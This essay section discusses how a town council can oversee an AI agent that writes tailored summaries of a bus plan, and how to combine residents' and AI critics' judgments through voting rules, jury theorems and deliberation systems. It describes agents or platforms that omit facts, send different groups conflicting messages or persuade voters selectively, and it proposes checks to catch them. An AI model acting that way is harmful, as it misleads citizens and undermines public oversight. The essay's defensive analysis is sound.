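A similar problem arises when governments use AI to summarise what citizens tell them. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that every summary determines what readers see and what they miss. Two of her proposed standards would also suit reports to citizens. People should be able to trace a summary to the evidence, and those it represents should be able to contest it. In the town, an older resident could then follow a link from "shorter waits" to the full table, and demand a correction if her version had left out the stops.

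### Checks a town could run

The simplest precaution is to publish every version, along with a list of which groups received it and when. If everyone in a group must receive the same text, the agent can't send messages to a random half of the town. These precautions make private persuasion harder. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) notes that a prosecutor could influence a verdict more effectively by speaking to each juror alone, which American courts prohibit.

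Publishing helps only if somebody compares the versions, so the council could also *swap summaries between groups*. It could give a random sample of shift workers both their own summary and the school families', then see whether they vote differently from other shift workers. In the timetable example, they would switch from yes to no. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) gives a general reason to expect swaps to help. If one person sees everything that another sees, an informant is less able to push the two people's beliefs in opposite directions. But swaps can't reveal a fact that every version leaves out, so they would not have saved the older residents' stops.

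The council has to compare the summaries with the shared record to find such gaps. It can find contradictions by checking each statement against the consequence table. If the table is consistent and every statement follows from it, no two summaries can contradict each other. For 30 summaries, this takes 30 checks instead of the 435 needed to compare every pair. The council may still want a person to read a few pairs side by side, because vague phrases such as "better access" can pass these checks.

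For omissions, the council can use the swing weights to calculate how much of what each group cares about appears in its summary:

| | Included | Left out | Share of the group's weight included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers | Night service, wait | Cost, access | 70% |
| School families | Wait, cost | Access, night service | 70% |
| Older residents | Wait, cost | Access, night service | 40% |

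The older residents' summary is the worst. A reasonable omission rule would add attributes in order of weight, highest first, until the summary covers at least 80% of the total weight. The older residents' version would then start with the lost stops, the families' version would also include them, and all four attributes would appear somewhere in the set. The council could test recoverability by giving all the summaries to someone who hasn't seen the table and asking them to fill it in.

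This rule depends on knowing what each group cares about, and a group's average can hide what matters to individual members. A shift worker on the Millside estate may be about to lose her only stop, but the shift workers' version could reach 90% without mentioning it, by covering night service, the wait and the cost. The council could reduce this risk by starting every version with the same list of each group's largest gain and largest loss, which would take six lines for three groups.

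If several AI critics assess the plan, the council should probably publish each critic's verdict as well. Feddersen and Gradwohl, in *Decentralized Advice*, study experts who advise two city managers on whether to build solar plants. One manager wants at least a 75% chance that a plant will be cost-effective, the other is satisfied with 25%, and the experts would build at 50%. If the managers see only a joint recommendation, they learn at most part of what the experts know. If they see each expert's vote, all the experts vote honestly under some conditions, because exaggerating to persuade the cautious manager might mislead the eager one. With only one manager, open votes would reveal nothing. Honest voting also requires the experts to vote at the same time, so the council should collect all the critics' verdicts before publishing any of them.

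### Privacy and reading time

One drawback of publishing everything is that an agent may become less frank with the council if a bus manufacturer can read every word. The council could keep prices in a confidential annex and let an independent auditor compare it with the public versions.

Reading the summaries also takes time. Suppose the town has 12 tailored summaries of 300 words each. At 240 words a minute, a resident needs just over a minute to read her own and 15 minutes to read them all. For 20,000 adults, the totals are about 420 hours and 5,000 hours. Most people will read only their own version, which is acceptable as long as a few journalists, critics or suspicious neighbours read the rest and can make themselves heard. For a plan as simple as the example, the council should give everyone the four-row table instead.

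Privacy becomes a bigger problem as summaries become more personal. The most useful sentence for an older resident might be "Your nearest stop will be 650 m away instead of 200 m", but the agent needs her address to write it. If her summary also reflects her health, publishing it could reveal her condition to neighbours. The council could publish the template without personal details and have an auditor check a random sample of the complete summaries. If 2% of 10,000 personal summaries leave out a lost stop, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

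For facts that depend only on location, the town could offer a public page where anyone can enter any address and see what the plan would change there. A resident wouldn't have to reveal who she was, and she could look up her neighbours' streets as easily as her own.

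## How judgments are combined when nobody has seen the whole plan

Residents who have read one summary or looked up one street have judged only part of the plan. The council has to turn their answers into one decision, and how it combines them can change the result.

Suppose the agent adds a door-to-door minibus for people who lose their stop. Everyone agrees that the council should adopt the plan if the minibus will replace the lost stops and the cost is bearable, and should otherwise reject it. The three groups are equal in size and answer like this:

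| | The minibus will replace the lost stops | The cost is bearable | Adopt the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| School families | Yes | No | No |
| Older residents | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each group's answers are consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges, where one majority may find that a contract was valid, another that the defendant broke it, and a third that the defendant isn't liable.

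The plan passes if the council votes on the two conditions and derives its decision from the results, which is called the *premise-based* procedure. It fails under the *conclusion-based* procedure, in which the council votes only on the plan itself.

When a decision depends on three or more conditions and a group votes on each one separately, the group can approve something that all its members oppose. List and Pettit imagine three employees who would give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two to one even though all three oppose the purchase.

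List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can avoid the problem entirely. If a rule accepts any consistent set of individual answers and treats all people and all questions alike, it can give the group answers that are incomplete, inconsistent or missing something that follows from them.

The town therefore has to give something up. It could let a chairperson settle such conflicts, or require large majorities, which would leave some questions undecided. It could also hope that discussion changes residents' views enough to make the majority's answers consistent. This would happen if residents could stand in a single row so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. The majority would then always agree with the person in the middle, whose answers are consistent. The three groups in the table can't form such a row.

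The premise-based procedure doesn't treat all questions alike, and it requires agreement on which ones come first. Most residents may judge the minibus first and use that judgment to assess the plan. But an older resident who is already sure that the plan would strand her may conclude that the minibus can't be good enough.

### Who gains from the choice of procedure

When a plan must meet several conditions, an agent that wants it approved should prefer a separate vote on each condition, because it can win each vote with a different majority. When any one reason would be enough to justify the plan, the agent should prefer a single vote on the plan itself. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* describes a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat, but for different reasons, such as its beauty, religious significance or value to tourism. If no reason has a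 majority, a vote on the reasons would reject a policy that everyone supports.

For factual questions, the better procedure depends on what people are good at judging. Suppose each of 101 panel members has a 65% chance of judging correctly whether the minibus will work and, independently, the same chance of judging correctly whether the cost forecast will hold. If both are true, each member has a 42% chance of judging both correctly (0.65 × 0.65). A vote on the plan would then approve it about 6% of the time, while separate votes on the two conditions would approve it more than 99% of the time.

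The conclusion-based procedure is better when people can tell that something is wrong but not what. List's example is a space agency's board deciding whether a shuttle is safe. Suppose the bus plan has a serious fault and each of 101 reviewers has a 60% chance of sensing it, but those who do spread their suspicions evenly over ten parts of the plan. If the reviewers voted on the whole plan, they would reject it about 98% of the time. If they voted on each part separately, they would approve all ten, since only about six of them would object to any one part.

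Separate panels can also miss clashes between parts. One panel might approve charging every bus from midnight while another approves a timetable that runs until 01:00. Each decision is sensible on its own, but a bus can't charge at the depot while it's on the road. Somebody has to check how the parts fit together, and an AI critic that can read all 300 steps is probably the best candidate.

People may also misreport their judgments to get the decision they want. If the council uses the premise-based procedure and votes on the conditions, school families can defeat the plan by saying that they distrust the minibus, even though they don't. According to *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, conclusion-based voting is less open to this kind of misreporting. List explains that when everybody cares mainly about the final decision and votes accordingly, both procedures produce the same decision.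 But the premise-based procedure would leave the council with a false record of why the town refused.

Another reason to be wary of majority votes on the conditions in the bus example is that each condition concerns some people more directly than others. The families who can't bear the cost know their own budgets, and the people who doubt the minibus are the ones who would have to use it. Shift workers' votes don't change whether a family can afford 215 euros. The council could put each question only to the people it concerns, in which case both conditions would fail. This doesn't treat everyone alike, so it makes sense only for questions about people's own circumstances.

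An easy precaution is to ask residents about the conditions and the plan together. If the answers conflict, the council can find out why before it decides.

### Many voters and one report

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. His *jury theorem* assumes that each judge is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and that the judges' errors are independent. For an odd number *n* of judges, the chance that the majority is right is

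$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

Secret ballots don't make errors independent. People who never influence each other can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence, share the same concepts or sat in the same noisy room (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). If 101 residents all follow one summary that is right 60% of the time, the group is right 60% of the time. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves more generally that as a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence isn't misleading.

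A town can learn only so much from a vote on one agent's consequence report. Suppose the report points to the right decision 80% of the time, and each resident independently has a 60% chance of voting the way it points. A single resident is right 56% of the time, a majority of 101 residents is right 79% of the time, and a majority of 20,000 is right 80% of the time. When the report is misleading, a larger vote makes the wrong decision more likely. A landslide is therefore weak evidence that a plan is good if everyone read the same report.

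The council would gain more from extra reports than from extra voters. If it had three reports, each right 80% of the time with independent errors, at least two would be right about 90% of the time. But agents that run on the same model or use the same traffic data may well repeat each other's errors. Bus drivers and residents can add some independent information, since part of what they know doesn't come from any report.

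An agent that sends people different messages can make a large vote less reliable than a single voter. *Social Media and Democracy* (Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman, 2022) describes a platform that tries to make option A win. Each voter has private information that is right 55% of the time, so without the platform a large electorate would nearly always choose correctly. If A is better, the platform tells everybody so. If B is better, it tells each voter the truth with 30% probability and otherwise says that A is better.

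Although voters know the platform's strategy and reason correctly, a voter who hears that A is better should think A is probably better, whatever her own information suggests. When B is better, about 70% of voters therefore choose A, so a large electorate almost always gets it wrong, whereas a single voter would be right 30% of the time. No such scheme can succeed if the voters' own information is right more than about 71% of the time, so residents who know their own streets well are much harder to mislead about them.

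All these results apply only to questions with a right answer, such as whether the minibus will arrive on time.

### Combining views in words

A vote on fixed questions also records no opinions on anything the questions leave out, so researchers have built systems in which people write down their views and language models combine them.

The best known is Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which looks for a statement that people with different views can endorse. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

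1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best drafts, which the members then vote on.
5. The members criticise the winner, and the system revises it in the same way.

DeepMind ran the experiments in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements gave majorities and minorities weight in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minorities more than their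 share. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval.

People may like a statement because it is vague, but a vague statement, like a vague aim, wouldn't settle whether to close a stop. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes a more basic objection to Volpe: a system that searches for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and Habermas never argued that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

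By 2026, Tessler and colleagues were presenting the machine as an example of how AI might help combine wide participation, equal influence and careful discussion, though they said much work remained. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies people's attention as the bottleneck. The machine can process thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back for the next round, so Habermolt gives them AI delegates.

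*Generative social choice*, which Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces a short list of statements, each representing a share of the population. The statements may contradict each other, because the method isn't designed to find agreement. Fish and colleagues proved that if the language model answers perfectly, every group large enough to deserve a statement and united enough to agree on one will be represented. In a pilot with hundreds of participants, the system produced five statements about how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

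Language models make errors, so in *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved a weaker guarantee that declines gradually as those errors grow. They also limited the total length of the list of statements. If 100 residents share 200 words, each controls two, so ten who agree have enough for a 20-word statement. The program looks for a statement that many people strongly approve of and checks that those people control enough words for it. It then adds the statement to the list, sets aside the people it represents, and repeats the process with the rest, accepting weaker approval if necessary.

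The new rule gives each opinion a share of the words proportional to the number of people who hold it. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, the nine get 90% of the words. A list with one equally long statement from each side would make the group look evenly split, which is a common distortion. In tests on drug reviews and an online discussion of city improvements, the system did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

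For the bus plan, such a list would show the council what residents think and roughly how many hold each view, but the council would still need another rule to choose a network. The list also weights views only by how many residents hold them, so if 2% of residents would lose their only bus to the dialysis clinic, they get about 2% of the words.

### Who votes and by which rule

The rule and the choice of voters can both matter a great deal. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, studied simulated juries that chose between possible answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman gave the jurors values meant to be typical of the 16th, 20th or 21st century, and compared four voting rules:

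- *Plurality* picks the option with the most first choices.
- *Instant runoff* repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes.
- *Borda count* gives each option points for its place in every ranking.
- *Copeland's method* picks the option that wins the most head-to-head majority votes.

Freedman drew 200 juries of 30 for each combination of question and jury type, and recorded the most frequent winner under each of four voting rules: plurality, instant runoff, Borda count and Copeland's method. When all jurors came from the same century, the rules agreed in seven of nine cases. When juries mixed all three centuries equally, the rules agreed on one of the three questions. On the other two, the answer that 16th-century juries preferred won under plurality and instant runoff, while the one that 20th-century juries preferred won under Borda count and Copeland's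 method.

A likely reason is that the 16th-century jurors agreed with each other much more than the 20th-century jurors did. Plurality and instant runoff depend on first choices, so they can favour a united minority, whereas the other two rules favour options that many people find acceptable. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. On one question, the option that won most often did so in only 41% of the mixed juries.

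Freedman invented the jurors' values and considers three questions too few to draw general conclusions about when the voting rule matters. Still, the result suggests that a council should choose its rule before it sees the votes, especially if the panel is diverse.

The result also depends on which options are offered. Language models tend to draft several similar answers, which split the vote under plurality voting. If an agent offers three nearly identical networks with late-night buses, today's service could win even if most residents would prefer any of the three. Freedman prefers instant runoff because adding a near-copy of an option doesn't change the outcome.

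### How much people care

None of these four rules considers how strongly people feel. The swing weights from the earlier example give these scores for the original plan, the compromise with 14-minute waits and 84% of homes near a stop, and today's service:

| | Original plan | Compromise | Today's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.3 |
| School families | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
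| Older residents | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.3 |

The original plan wins under all four voting rules, because two groups out of three rank it first. The compromise wins narrowly on the average, and by a wide margin under a rule, often called *Rawlsian* after the philosopher John Rawls, that counts only the least satisfied group.

Tessler and colleagues explain why the Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of scores, which an earlier version used. Adding up scores assumes that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. If older residents scored today's service 1 and the other two options 0, today's service would have the highest average. If everybody exaggerated like this, the average would turn into a plurality vote and the original plan would win. The Rawlsian rule is even more vulnerable to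 exaggeration, since any group can block an option by scoring it zero.

Swing weights make exaggeration harder because they have to add up to 1, but they don't prevent it. Older residents who put all their weight on access would still change the result in favor of today's service, by 0.57 to 0.55.

The council can protect the people who lose most without relying on their scores. It could rule out any network that leaves a home more than 800 m from a stop or cuts off the clinic, then let residents rank the options that remain. Residents can check such limits on a map, so nobody gains by overstating a loss. But a resident who cares unusually strongly about something the limits don't cover gets no extra weight.

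### Fairness across many decisions

A town that makes many decisions can make up for a group's loss in one by favoring that group in another. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) calls it *temporal pluralism* when a system reflects different stakeholders' values at different times.

One example is an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food. It then multiplies the counts to get a measure that economists call *Nash welfare*. The product is zero if any friend has never had their preferred food, and for a given total it is highest when the counts are equal.

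Suppose the bus town makes six small decisions, each of which can go one group's way. In one sequence, shift workers get the first two, school families the next two and older residents the last two. In another, the groups take turns. Each group gets its way twice in both sequences, so a *long-term* evaluation that looks only at the end scores both at 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

A *periodic* evaluation, which multiplies the scores taken after every three decisions, distinguishes the two sequences. Halfway through the first sequence, older residents have had nothing, so the score at that point is zero, and so is the product. With turn-taking, the score is 1 halfway through and 8 at the end, for a product of 8. An *anytime* evaluation, which includes the score after every decision, would give both sequences zero because two groups always have nothing after the first decision. The council therefore has to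 decide how long a group can reasonably wait.

When the stakes differ, a series of majority votes can leave every group worse off even if each group wins most of them. Instead of counting wins, the council could track the quality of each group's service, such as the share of its members who can reach the places they need. Klassen and colleagues also warn that a system scored on satisfying everybody may have an incentive to make people's preferences more alike, because similar preferences are easier to satisfy.

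Preferences can change on their own as well, so the council can't reuse old answers for ever. Freedman suggests keeping only recent jurors and shows how to limit the error. If people's values shift by at most *δ* per period and the jury contains answers from the last *ω* periods, the use of old answers adds an error of at most

$$\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

If views in the town shift by at most 2 points a year on some scale, five years of answers are out of date by at most 4 points on average. Using fewer years makes the answers more current but the jury smaller.

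### Choosing a rule for each of the five answers

For consequence reports, the council should usually have residents rank a short list of options that already meet its limits on individual losses. If it trusts people to answer honestly, it can average their swing weights instead, which captures how much they care. In either case, a second report from an independent source would improve accuracy more than a higher turnout would.

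Votes on public aims need more caution, because voting on each aim separately can produce another form of the discursive dilemma. Suppose no network can provide shorter waits, 85% access and an unchanged cost all at once, and each group wants a different two of the three. Every aim then passes by two to one, even though the three are incompatible. The same thing can happen if the town adopts the aims months apart.

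List and Pettit describe a remedy, which is to require a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* when there are *k* questions. That is more than two-thirds for three aims and more than 90% for ten, so a town voting on ten aims might adopt hardly any. Letting residents choose between complete packages that the agent has shown to be feasible would be more practical, though the town would then rely on the agent's claims about what is feasible.

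When AI critics dispute particular facts, judges can vote on each fact separately, perhaps with more weight given to confident judges. They should also vote on whether the plan as a whole seems sound, to catch faults that people sense but can't locate. The judges should hear from critics who draw on different sources of evidence, so that an error in one source is less likely to mislead them all.

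Instant runoff suits panels of representatives that choose among several AI-drafted options. If the panel also has to report what the public thinks, a proportional list of statements is more informative than one agreed text. AI delegates should submit rankings, because delegates that submit scores can exaggerate the preferences of everyone they represent.

A majority vote on each change is enough for small, reversible plans, as long as the council also reviews the running record of each group's gains and losses while it can still undo the changes.
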